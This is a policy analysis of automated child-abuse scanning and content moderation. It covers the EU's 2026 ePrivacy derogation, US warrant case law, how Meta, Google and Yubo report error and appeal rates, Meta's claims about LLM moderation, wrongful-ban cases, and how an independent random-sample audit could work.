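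The EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, has covered email and chat services since December 2020, so scanning private messages for abuse material needs a legal exception. Regulation 2021/1232 provided a temporary one, with conditions that included human oversight. It was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the Commission proposed a two-year extension.

In March 2026, Parliament wanted to narrow the rules so that providers could look for new material and grooming only in targeted cases, after a concrete report from a user, a trusted reporter or a competent body, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted the Commission's proposal unamended, and talks had failed by 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations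 on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). On 26 March, Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to its own record, and the exception lapsed.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue their voluntary measures, according to apd.cat's *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages* (2026). But the exception that gave them legal cover to scan had lapsed, along with its specific duty to have a person confirm new material. The GDPR still applied to any company that kept scanning.

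In July the Council tried again with a new regulation. On 9 July, 314 members of Parliament voted to reject its text and 276 voted against rejection, with 17 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. The rejection failed because at this stage of the procedure it needed an absolute majority of all members, which was 360, as the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) explains. Parliament amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted communications, and the regulation survived when a second attempt at rejection failed by 276 votes to 286.

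The Council accepted the amendments on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). The resulting Regulation 2026/1881 was published on 28 July, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian record of EU legislation. The regulation took effect three days later, almost four months after the old exception lapsed, and runs until 3 April 2028.

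Articles in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) require providers to ensure human oversight of the scanning and, "where necessary", human intervention. A person must also confirm any previously unidentified material or suspected grooming before the provider reports it to the police or to an organisation such as NCMEC. The 2021 regulation contained the same two duties. Neither requires a person to look at every report, so when a picture matches the hash of a verified abuse image, the provider can report it without anyone opening the file.

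The confirmation duty also covers only reports. The regulation allows a provider to block an account over suspected abuse without a person confirming the suspicion first. The provider must then tell the user how to complain to the company and to a data protection authority, and that they can go to court. The confirmation duty wouldn't have protected Mark, because Google's staff reviewed his photos before they reported him.

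A user who wants to contest a report may also run out of time. Providers have to delete the data within 12 months of identifying the suspected abuse, and sooner if they no longer need it. Mark learned of the police search about ten months after Google flagged his photos. Under this rule he would have had at most two months left to obtain the data from Google.

The regulation requires providers to use technology that limits errors "to the maximum extent possible" and to correct the consequences of any errors without delay. Providers must publish the "numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" for each technology, with the first figures due by the end of January 2027. The articles don't specify whether a ratio means the share of flags that are wrong or the share of innocent messages that are flagged. As the Microsoft example showed, the two can differ by a factor of thousands or more.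 The Commission has three months from the regulation's start to design a standard reporting form, which could specify which ratio providers must report.

Member states must also publish statistics on the reports police receive, the children identified and the offenders convicted. The regulation does not require them to count the people whom providers reported and investigators cleared.

The provider is legally responsible and can rely on the exception only while it meets the conditions. If it reports new images without human confirmation, it risks breaching the confidentiality rules. It also has to decide which outside organisations it can share users' data with under the GDPR.

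### Reports and warrants in the United States

US federal law requires a provider that learns of apparent child abuse material on its service to report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. It doesn't require the provider to search for such material, or to have a person look at a file before reporting it. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. A provider that reports an innocent customer is usually immune from lawsuits over the report, with exceptions such as malice or intentional misconduct. Providers therefore risk far more money by knowingly failing to report than by reporting an innocent customer.

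Human review by a company can affect whether police need a warrant to open a file. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court held that officers without a warrant may repeat a private party's search but may not go beyond it. Employees of a delivery company had opened a damaged package and found white powder, so the agents who then looked inside learned nothing new. If Google's software matches a photo that no employee has opened, it is unclear whether an officer who opens it is repeating Google's search or going further.

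Two appeals courts have allowed police to open such a file without a warrant. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), Microsoft's PhotoDNA had matched files that the defendant uploaded to cloud storage. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the detective who opened them merely confirmed what the match had already shown. The Sixth Circuit took a similar view in *United States v. Miller* (2020), a Kentucky case about files in a Gmail account. It found that the match made the contents virtually certain, partly because a Google employee had earlier viewed an image with the same hash. But the defendant hadn't disputed that hash matching is reliable, so the ruling is weak evidence that it is.

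The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, disagreed in *United States v. Wilson*, the case of the four email attachments that Google reported automatically. The court objected that the officer learned more than Google had told him. Google's report gave only a general category for the images, but the officer saw exactly what they showed and used this to apply for search warrants. The court also objected that the employee who had once classified a matching image had never opened Wilson's own files. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that the reliability of the matching matters when police ask a judge for a warrant but doesn't remove the need for one. The court threw out Wilson's conviction.

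In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, also held that police should have obtained a warrant. But it allowed the evidence and upheld the conviction because the officers had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

NCMEC's analysts may face the same limit. The Tenth Circuit held in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that NCMEC counts as a government body or agent for this purpose. AOL's filter had matched one of an email's four attachments, and an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four attachments without a warrant. The court treated this as a search that went beyond the one AOL had done.

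These rulings give companies a practical reason to view files before reporting them. If an employee has viewed a file, police can generally view it without a warrant, but in California and New York they must first get a warrant to open an unviewed one. Investigators have complained about the extra work that unviewed reports cause. For an innocent customer, the warrant requirement adds a second check, though not necessarily a strong one, because the judge has to decide whether a match makes a crime probable, usually without seeing the picture.

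All five appeals court cases concerned hash matching. The argument in *Miller* would be harder to apply to a picture that only a novel-material classifier has flagged, because nobody has viewed an earlier copy and the score is an estimate. Even under that court's reasoning, the police would probably need a warrant to open the file unless a company employee had already opened it.

### Testing whether the review works

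A company can meet a legal duty of human review with reviewers who confirm every flag the classifier raises. The text of a law doesn't show whether this happens, and court rulings show little, because judges see only the cases people bring and the facts the parties dispute. Ben Green, a critic of human oversight rules, doubts that people can provide the oversight these rules require.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14 of the AI Act, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that a reviewer exists, has been trained and can override the system. An experiment could measure how the reviewer uses that power. For example, an inspector might slip 100 innocent family photos into a queue of flagged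 images and count how many the reviewers clear. If they cleared 40, the company would still pass the checklist, but at that rate it would report 60 of every 100 families the classifier wrongly flagged.

None of the laws discussed here requires such an experiment. But the DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditor could run the experiment.

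## Error and appeal figures from deployed systems

Several companies publish figures on their systems' mistakes, but they don't all count the same thing. The European Commission's November 2025 report on voluntary message scanning includes 2023 and 2024 data from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo. None of them used the Commission's standard form, which they said had arrived too late in the reporting period. Each gave one combined error ratio instead of a separate one for each technology.

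### Error ratios in the Commission's report

| Company | Error ratio for 2024 | How the company calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm, divided by all hash matches |
| Yubo | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action, divided by all flagged cases |
| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items and account actions reversed, divided by all items it acted on |
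| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | Account actions reversed, divided by appeals |
| Microsoft | None | It said it had too little data |

Google's 0.54 percent is the share of flags that human reviewers rejected. It covers only hash matching, not the kind of classifier that flagged Mark's photos. The counts are small, so the fall from 18 rejections in 1,576 matches in 2023 (1.14 percent) to 10 in 1,834 could be partly chance.

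Appeals to Google suggest a higher error rate. In 2024, 216 users appealed against a suspension and Google reinstated 19 accounts, about 9 percent. It reported 503 accounts that year for sending abuse material. If those were also the accounts it suspended, Google reversed 3.8 percent of its suspensions, seven times the published error ratio. But some appeals could concern suspensions from the year before, and Google may have reinstated some accounts for reasons other than a false match. The Commission draws no conclusions from the appeal figures, partly because the companies did not explain why they reinstated accounts.

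Yubo's 13 percent, down from 20 percent in 2023, is also a share of flags, but it covers new material and grooming. Both are harder to recognise than a copy of a known file, so the gap between 0.54 and 13 percent doesn't mean that Google's software is better than Yubo's. A moderator may also take no action on a suspicious conversation because there is too little evidence to suspend anyone.

Google and Yubo count mistakes that their own reviewers caught, while Meta counts mistakes discovered after it had removed content or restricted an account. Meta's 0.12 percent figure therefore excludes false flags that its reviewers dismissed before it took any action.

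Yubo's data show how much the error ratio depends on the method used to calculate it. In 2024, Yubo received 31 complaints about child-safety suspensions and reinstated nobody, so Meta's method would have given an error ratio of 0 percent instead of 13 percent. Microsoft reversed decisions on 34 items but reported no appeals, so a count of successful appeals would have missed all of these mistakes.

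### Why appeals undercount mistakes

In 2024 users appealed Meta's actions on about 76,900 items, and Meta restored about 1,800 of them, or 2.3 percent. That is about 20 times the ratio Meta reported, which divided the same 1,800 reversals by a larger total.

Neither percentage is the share of Meta's actions that were wrong. The 0.12 percent is calculated as if Meta was right about the roughly 1.42 million items that nobody appealed. The 2.3 percent excludes those items, but people who appeal are not a random sample of those Meta acted against. Both figures also count a wrongly rejected appeal as a correct decision. Google rejected Mark's appeals, so by this method his suspension would not count as an error.

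If Meta never reverses a correct decision, its ratio is the product of three quantities:

reversals ÷ actions = true error rate × share of wronged users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

If every wronged user appealed and won, the true error rate would be 0.12 percent. But suppose that 30,000 of the 1.5 million actions were wrong, which is 2 percent. If one in ten of those users appealed, Meta would receive 3,000 justified appeals, and if it accepted 60 percent of them, it would restore 1,800 items. The published figures would be identical. (If Meta sometimes restores material that did break the rules, the true rate could also be slightly below 0.12 percent.)

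An innocent person accused of sharing child abuse material may not appeal, because they fear drawing more attention to themselves or don't know that they can. A guilty person loses little by appealing.

The appeal process also affects the ratio, because if a company makes appealing harder, its error ratio falls even though it makes just as many mistakes. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (EU Reporter, 2025). Meta's ratio fell from 0.32 percent in 2023 to 0.12 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share of items that users appealed fell from 7.1 to 5.1 percent, and the share of appeals that succeeded fell from 4.6 to 2.3 percent. More accurate detection could explain this, but so could a more discouraging appeal process or stricter reviewers.

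### Results from Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body, can reconsider rejected appeals without relying on the platform's own staff. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre made more than 10,200 decisions. It saw the disputed content in about 2,900 of these cases and overturned the platform in 59 percent of them. In the other 7,378, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided in the user's favour by default.

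| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left a reported post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Only the decisions on removals and suspensions concern false positives. Nearly three quarters of the decisions on content were about posts that a platform had left up, so the 59 percent figure mostly concerns false negatives. Three civil society groups that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of those cases, and the centre sided with them 68 percent of the time. Without these cases, the overall figure would be about 54 percent. The centre can sometimes use a link from the user to review a post that is still online, but it depends on the platform for access to a post that has been removed.

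The centre overturned 65 percent of removals for restricted goods and 48 percent of those for adult nudity, but restored none of the 12 posts that platforms had removed as misinformation. In a case from its first reporting period that resembles Mark's, Facebook had removed a Polish photo showing how to check for testicular cancer, and the centre's reviewers decided that it qualified for the medical exception to the nudity rules, according to Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025). The centre doesn't take cases about child abuse material, so it could not have helped an EU parent in Mark's position, and its results can't be used to check the Commission's error ratios.

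A dispute body can overturn half of the removals it reviews even if the platform gets far fewer of its removals wrong, because users whose posts were wrongly removed are more likely to file a dispute. Suppose that a platform removes a million posts and is right about 99 percent of them. If one in 100 of the 10,000 wronged users files a dispute, but only one in 10,000 of the other 990,000 does, the body receives 100 wrongful removals and 99 justified ones. Because of this selection effect, it overturns about half of its cases, although the platform's precision is 99 percent.

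Disputes are selected a second time after they arrive, because the platform has to send the centre the content. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of them. The 35 percent figure is too low for suspensions in general if Meta mostly supplied content in clear-cut cases, and too high if it mostly did so in doubtful ones. The centre also asks only for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, while a platform may have banned the account for a series of posts.

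The default decisions don't show whether the platform was right. Counting them with the overturned decisions would give users a success rate of 88 percent, but in most of those cases the platform hadn't sent the disputed content. Some platforms say they can't locate it, and some send only the text of the user's profile. In 2025 a YouTube spokesperson told Courthouse News that the centre lacked "the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing user data, and that YouTube would first want an agreement that complied with the GDPR. The objection has some merit because a disputed video or comment can contain personal data about people who never filed a dispute. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement and sent its first items, though it still argues that comments fall outside the DSA.

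Even when the centre finds a mistake, the platform may not accept the finding. In the cases from the three civil society groups, the centre knew of only a handful of its decisions that platforms had carried out. A platform that rejects a ruling can keep counting its original decision as correct.

### Meta's samples of removed content

Since December 2025, Meta has published an estimate, independent of appeals, of what share of the content it acted on really broke its rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company draws a sample of this content and has people label each item again. Content is equally likely to be sampled whether or not the user appealed. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements.

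Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. By the middle of 2026, the averages were around 91 and 92 percent, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Between 8 and 9 percent of removals were therefore wrong, roughly 70 times the 0.12 percent ratio Meta gave the Commission.

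The Commission's figure covers child abuse material involving EU users, while the precision estimate covers most of Meta's rules worldwide, including those on spam, where mistakes may be more common. Some of the gap could therefore reflect a real difference in error rates. But Meta's sample also includes mistakes that nobody appealed, which the Commission's figure leaves out.

Meta prefers to describe the same errors as less than 0.1 percent of everything people post. Both descriptions can be true, because Meta removes less than 1 percent of posts. Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*.

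Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains why the company estimates precision separately for each type of violation and then adds up the mistakes, rather than multiplying all removals by one overall error rate. The volumes differ widely by type. On Facebook, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of items of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million items as spam with 95 percent precision and 10 million for incitement with 70 percent. It then makes 18 million mistakes, and its overall precision is 94 percent. That overall figure would be of little use to someone whose political post Meta removed as incitement, because the chance of a mistake in that category is 30 percent.

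An average over several months can also hide a short failure. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period", but still described its mistake rate for the quarter as otherwise consistent.

Precision can also improve because a platform removes less. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, from Denmark's Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet, cites an analysis by the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut the volume of its moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 percent during 2025. If Meta gave up the most doubtful removals first, the effect would be the same as raising the threshold for removal.

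Catching the extra misses also requires sampling content that the platform did not remove. Meta does this to estimate prevalence, which is how often users see violating content. Facebook (2019) argued that it needed this measure because some harmful posts are never detected or reported. But the estimate depends heavily on who labels the samples. At the end of 2025, prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, which Meta attributed to new training and procedures that changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

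Meta announced in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. In its next report, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Meta credits the fall to its use of large language models in enforcement. The fall may be real, but if similar models remove posts and label the sample used to measure prevalence, they could miss the same posts both times and count them as harmless.

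Meta's precision estimate mixes decisions by software with decisions by people, so it can't show which of them makes more mistakes. The labellers apply Meta's rules as Meta's staff understand them, and if they see only the post they may repeat the first reviewer's error. No published outside audit covers the metric. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, the accounting firm EY examined Meta's enforcement figures for October to December 2021. That was four years before Meta published precision, and EY assessed whether Meta had calculated its figures according to the stated criteria, which is a narrower question than whether the labels were right.

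### The claim of 13 percent fewer mistakes

Meta is replacing many of its human reviewers with language models and says that this reduces errors. In March, Meta (2026) reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60 percent lower. By June the company was claiming more broadly that its models made 13 percent fewer errors than humans and caught 10 percent more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The models had taken over about half of human moderation requests in 2025, and Meta planned to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026.

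In November, Meta gave The Guardian the same two percentages as results of its "latest tests" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta ran the tests itself and has published the two averages, but not the number of items tested, the languages and policies covered, the margin of error or the humans' error rate.

Without that last number, "13 percent fewer" could describe a fall from 1 percent to 0.87 percent or from 30 percent to 26. Meta's other figures allow a rough guess. Suppose that human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. If the model makes 13 percent fewer mistakes and finds 10 percent more violations, it removes 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, and precision rises from 90 to 92 percent. That would be a useful but modest improvement, and the drop in wrongful removals would be easy to cancel out. If Meta used the cheaper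 model to check twice as much similar content, wrongful removals would rise from 100 to 174.

Meta has also not said who decided which answers were correct. It can't have used the human reviewers' decisions as the standard, because the reviewers would then have made no mistakes. It may have used more experienced staff, or a panel of labellers like the one behind its precision estimate. According to The Decoder, the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If the people who set the standard had the same training and blind spots as those reviewers, a model could learn their shared mistakes, and those mistakes would be counted as correct.

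It is also unclear which human reviewers the model outperformed. A contractor with a few seconds per post is easier to outperform than a specialist who speaks the language and can read the rest of the thread.

An average also doesn't show differences between policies. If the 13 percent average includes the 60 percent reduction for sexual solicitation, the models must have reduced mistakes by less than 13 percent on at least one other policy, and may even have made more mistakes than people there. According to Dupré, employees told The Guardian that the systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they should leave up. The employees gave no error rates, and some of them have colleagues who lost their jobs to the change. Their account is compatible with Meta's, since a model can make fewer mistakes than people on average but more in Hungarian or on political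 satire.

### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission says the DSA's transparency reports should give error rates as well as accuracy, which ought to make companies easier to compare. The newest reports are also easier to process. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), published in February, has separate data files for automated tools, appeals and human staff. However, Meta says in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) that in some situations it could not provide data for Facebook alone.

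Even a correctly calculated accuracy figure can mislead. In the usual technical sense, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to leave innocent content alone. Only about one in 370,000 of the items that Microsoft scanned in 2024 was identified as abuse material. If those were the only abuse items, a scanner that never flagged anything would have been 99.9997 percent accurate. A company might instead use "accuracy" to mean precision, as Yubo does when it reports 87 percent for its grooming detection. Or it might count every automated removal that nobody successfully appealed as accurate, which has the same problems as Meta's 0.12 percent figure. Two companies that both report 99 percent accuracy could therefore differ enormously in how many innocent users they flag.

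### How a random-sample audit would work

Error rates would be comparable across companies only if every company's were measured the same way. Meta's precision estimate is the closest existing example, but an outside auditor would have to draw the sample and apply one definition of a mistake.

The auditor would sample at random from a complete log of automated flags, including those reviewers dismissed, whether or not anyone had appealed. Hash matches, new-material flags and grooming flags would need separate samples, because a combined figure would mostly reflect whichever technology flags the most. The auditor would also record whether software or a person had made the final decision. This would give two error rates for each technology, one for the software's flags and one for the actions that remained after human review and appeal. Google and Yubo currently report something like the first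 rate, while Meta's ratio is a poor substitute for the second.

At least two trained people would then label each item without knowing the platform's decision or each other's labels. They would need the surrounding messages and any explanation from the user. The auditor could also request explanations from a random subset of users who never appealed, unless that would interfere with an investigation. Not everyone would answer truthfully, but the labellers would have the context that Google's staff lacked in Mark's case.

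With a sample of 10,000 of Meta's 1.5 million actions, an auditor could easily tell a true error rate of 0.12 percent from one of 2 percent. The sample would contain about 12 mistakes at the lower rate and about 200 at the higher. No one can tell these rates apart from Meta's current figures. Google flagged so few items in the EU that an auditor could check all 1,834.

Testing Meta's claim about its language models would require a paired comparison. The model and the ordinary reviewers would judge the same random sample of posts, and a panel that had not seen either set of decisions would determine which decisions were correct. Meta would then publish figures for wrongful removals and missed violations for each language and policy, with margins of error.

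An audit would face practical obstacles. Few people may legally handle suspected child abuse images, so the auditor would probably have to work on the company's premises or through an authorised hotline. EU providers must delete data from message scanning within a year, so the auditor would have to sample recent decisions. Companies may also object that details of their detection methods would help offenders, though Facebook says in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) that it gave an outside advisory group confidential information on how it samples and labels content.

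The Oversight Board's *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls for regular audits of AI moderation based on actual performance. The annual DSA audits would be an obvious place for them, at least for public platforms, although Temu and the pornography site XNXX.com had published no audit report by December 2025, according to KPMG (2026). Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a company of Meta's size. If two people each spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 items, the labelling would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people.

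## Cases of wrongful flags and overloaded investigators

Without such audits, outsiders mostly learn how these systems fail from individual cases. A case can show what the software flagged, whether anyone checked the flag before the penalty, and what reversed the penalty. Cases don't reveal how often the same failure happens, because journalists and courts hear mainly from people who come forward. Companies seldom confirm which step went wrong, so outsiders sometimes have to infer the classifier's role.

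### Meta's account bans

During 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had banned them from Facebook or Instagram by mistake, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, which covered the bans in *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta acknowledged in June that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups, but denied there was a wider problem.

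Meta didn't tell these users which post had broken the rules. Lucia, a 21-year-old Texan who asked the BBC not to use her real name, guessed that software had misjudged a photo of her and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. She had also sent her younger sister videos that might have looked suspicious. Meta didn't confirm either explanation or say whether software or a person had made the decision.

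WMAR-2 News found two similar cases in Maryland. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'* describes a 2026 ban that Meta had not reversed when the article appeared.

| User | Accusation | Outcome | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucia, who hopes to work in juvenile justice | Child sexual exploitation | Meta restored the account about seven hours after a press enquiry | Just over two weeks without the account | BBC |
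| Yassmine Boussihmed, dress shop owner | Breach of "account integrity" | Meta restored her accounts after a press enquiry, then suspended the personal one again five minutes later | Clients, and access to more than 5,000 followers | BBC |
| Duncan Edmonstone, lung cancer patient | Breach of cybersecurity rules | Meta restored the account after 12 days | Contact with patient support groups | BBC |
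| Amy Kline, tutor, and Mackenzie Blake, student | Child exploitation | Meta restored both accounts after a press enquiry | An accusation that Meta would not explain, citing privacy and security | WMAR-2 News |
| Jasmine Ault | An unspecified breach of the rules | Meta closed her appeal within minutes | 20 years of photos and contacts | TechRadar |

Human review did not settle the case of Ryan, a former teacher from London, whose name the BBC also changed. Meta banned him in May 2025 for child exploitation. He spent a month appealing, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, he lost it again, along with his Facebook account, which came back two days later. Meta did not explain these decisions. Restoring the account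 may not have cleared whatever triggered the first ban, in which case the same software may have flagged him again.

Lucia, Boussihmed, Kline and Blake all got accounts back after a journalist contacted Meta. The timing doesn't prove that the enquiries caused this, and Lucia had also appealed, but seven hours is very fast after a two-week wait. If the enquiry did help, somebody at Meta could correct the mistake within a day, but the ordinary appeal hadn't reached that person. Journalists can't raise every case. Even if the BBC had raised all 500 cases with Meta, tens of thousands of complaints would have remained.

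A restored account doesn't prove that the ban was wrong, since Meta may restore some accounts to avoid bad publicity. Petitions are an even weaker guide to the number of mistakes, because people can sign without having lost an account. The BBC counted 36,000 signatures on a petition about wrongful bans, and WMAR-2 News later reported more than 65,000 on a petition about disabled accounts.

TikTok made a similar mistake in 2026 with a video by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. The video gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East, but TikTok's automated systems flagged it for "violent and criminal behaviour". TikTok rejected the charity's appeal without a meaningful explanation. It removed the strike against the charity's account only after the charity completed a quiz on the guidelines, and this did not restore the video. TikTok reinstated the video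 and admitted a moderation error after Full Fact published *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026).

In October 2026, Meta's software removed accounts belonging to No Kings, a US protest movement, because of an account's behaviour rather than its posts. The movement had scheduled nationwide demonstrations for that weekend. A Meta spokesman said a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour had triggered the action, which was "clearly taken in error", according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). Critics suspected censorship, but the automated removal doesn't by itself show a political motive.

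Meta apologised and said everything was working again. The Oversight Board said the accounts should have been in cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for certain prominent users, which would probably have prevented the error. That protection depends on somebody recognising in advance that an account is important, so it would not have helped Lucia or Ryan.

### The Oversight Board's first ruling on an account ban

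The ban that the Board upheld in June 2026 began with false negatives. Two posts on an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and Meta reviewed neither promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated her complaint twice, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*. After the first escalation, Meta removed a different post that insulted her. After the second, it found the threats and permanently disabled the account. She needed personal contacts to reach a human reviewer, much as Lucia and Boussihmed probably needed the BBC to reach one.

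Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. But on Instagram these restrictions only stop a user from broadcasting live. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, so it has no penalty between removing live video and removing the account. The Board suggests making an account read-only for a set period. This would also reduce the harm from false positives, since a two-week suspension is far easier to recover from than a permanent ban.

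Users may also struggle to tell how close they are to a ban. Meta says on one page that five strikes can lead to a 30-day restriction on creating content, and on another that it takes ten. Some violations, which the Board calls "one and done" cases, lead to a permanent ban without any earlier strikes. Under Meta's rules, these include posting child sexual exploitation content, so a single classifier error can lead to both a permanent ban and one of the most damaging accusations a user could face.

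More than 750 public comments on the case met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said that Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted, and others blamed intruders who had taken over their accounts. Some said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board treats these reports as anecdotal. Such fast rejections suggest that nobody read the users' explanations, but only Meta's records could confirm this.

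According to the Board, an appeal isn't effective if it repeats the same automated process with the same inputs. The same problem arises with two classifiers that make the same mistakes. The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons, and wants companies to prioritise human review in edge cases, especially for "one and done" violations. Someone still has to decide what counts as an edge case, and if that depends on the classifier's score, a photo it wrongly scores at 0.99 would not count as one.

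The Board's decision contains no formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot, although WMAR-2 News reported that Meta had 60 days to respond to them. The decision instead offers principles for the whole industry, such as telling users what part automation played in a ban and publishing the number of accounts disabled under each rule. In January, before the ruling, Meta promised in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) to implement the Board's decision. Since the Board upheld the ban, Meta could keep that promise without changing anything for other users. After the ruling, Meta promised more transparency, according to Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism*, but users in Colorado told the station that nothing had changed.

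In December 2026 the Board announced another account case, about an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation. Two users had reported the account, a human reviewer found that the picture broke the rules, and Meta disabled the account permanently. The owner didn't appeal, and Meta itself referred the case to the Board, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta also referred the first case, and in both cases the ban followed a human review. They are therefore poor tests of the bans that most commenters complained about, in which the user denies the accusation and no person seems to have reviewed the account.

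### Smaller review teams at Meta

In November 2026, Meta employees told The Guardian that job cuts had made mistakes harder to correct. Some review teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff. One employee tried to raise a problem with a content moderation team and found that Meta had dissolved the team, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, a Romanian account of the report. The cuts affected both outside contractors and the full-time staff who handled harder cases. The employee said that getting help had become much harder even for people who know someone at Meta, which is how the threatened journalist in the Board's case got her account heard.

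Meta denied that it enforces its rules according to politics and said that users can appeal. It also repeated its claim of 13 percent fewer mistakes. Even so, as the employees warned, automation can make a single mistake affect more posts. A reviewer who misunderstands a political joke might remove a few hundred posts in a week, while software that makes the same mistake could remove every copy within minutes.

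Employing more human reviewers also exposes more people to work that can harm them. Former contractors in Kenya sued after viewing graphic material for as little as $1.50 an hour, and described post-traumatic stress. Employing fewer reviewers spares some people this work but leaves fewer to handle appeals.

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Of these, 514 were on Meta's platforms, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). The group had counted 210 cases on those platforms in 2025, so the monthly average rose almost fivefold, from about 18 to 86. Some press reports overstated the rise by comparing the 210 cases with all 657 incidents. More wrongful removals could explain the increase, but so could better monitoring or more people knowing where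 to report. The group knew of a response in only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, and it couldn't tell whether a person had sent those responses.

### Tips that investigators could not use

A wrongful report to NCMEC also takes up police time. In February 2026, US child-abuse investigators testified in New Mexico's case against Meta that many of the company's tips were unusable. A tip can be unusable because it describes nothing criminal, or because it lacks the picture or message that would prove a crime. Only the first kind is a false positive, but an investigator has to open the report to tell which kind it is. If no Meta employee has viewed the attached file, police in some states also need a warrant to open it.

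Meta replied that it cooperates with the police, reports what the law requires and labels its tips so that investigators can see which are urgent.

The law may explain part of the volume of reports. Companies already had to report abuse images, and the REPORT Act of 2024 extended that duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement and raised the fines for failing to report. Enticement cases are harder to judge than images, because an adult's friendly message to a teenager may be innocent or the start of grooming.

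The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the law is the main cause, tips from other companies should also have risen, mostly for the newly covered offences. If Meta's software is the main cause, Meta's tips about ordinary abuse images should also have become worse, but other companies' tips should not have. The testimony isn't enough to tell which is right, and both could be true, since the law encourages companies to report doubtful cases and automation lets them send extra reports with little effort. NCMEC could help settle the question if police told it how they closed each tip and it published the results for each company.

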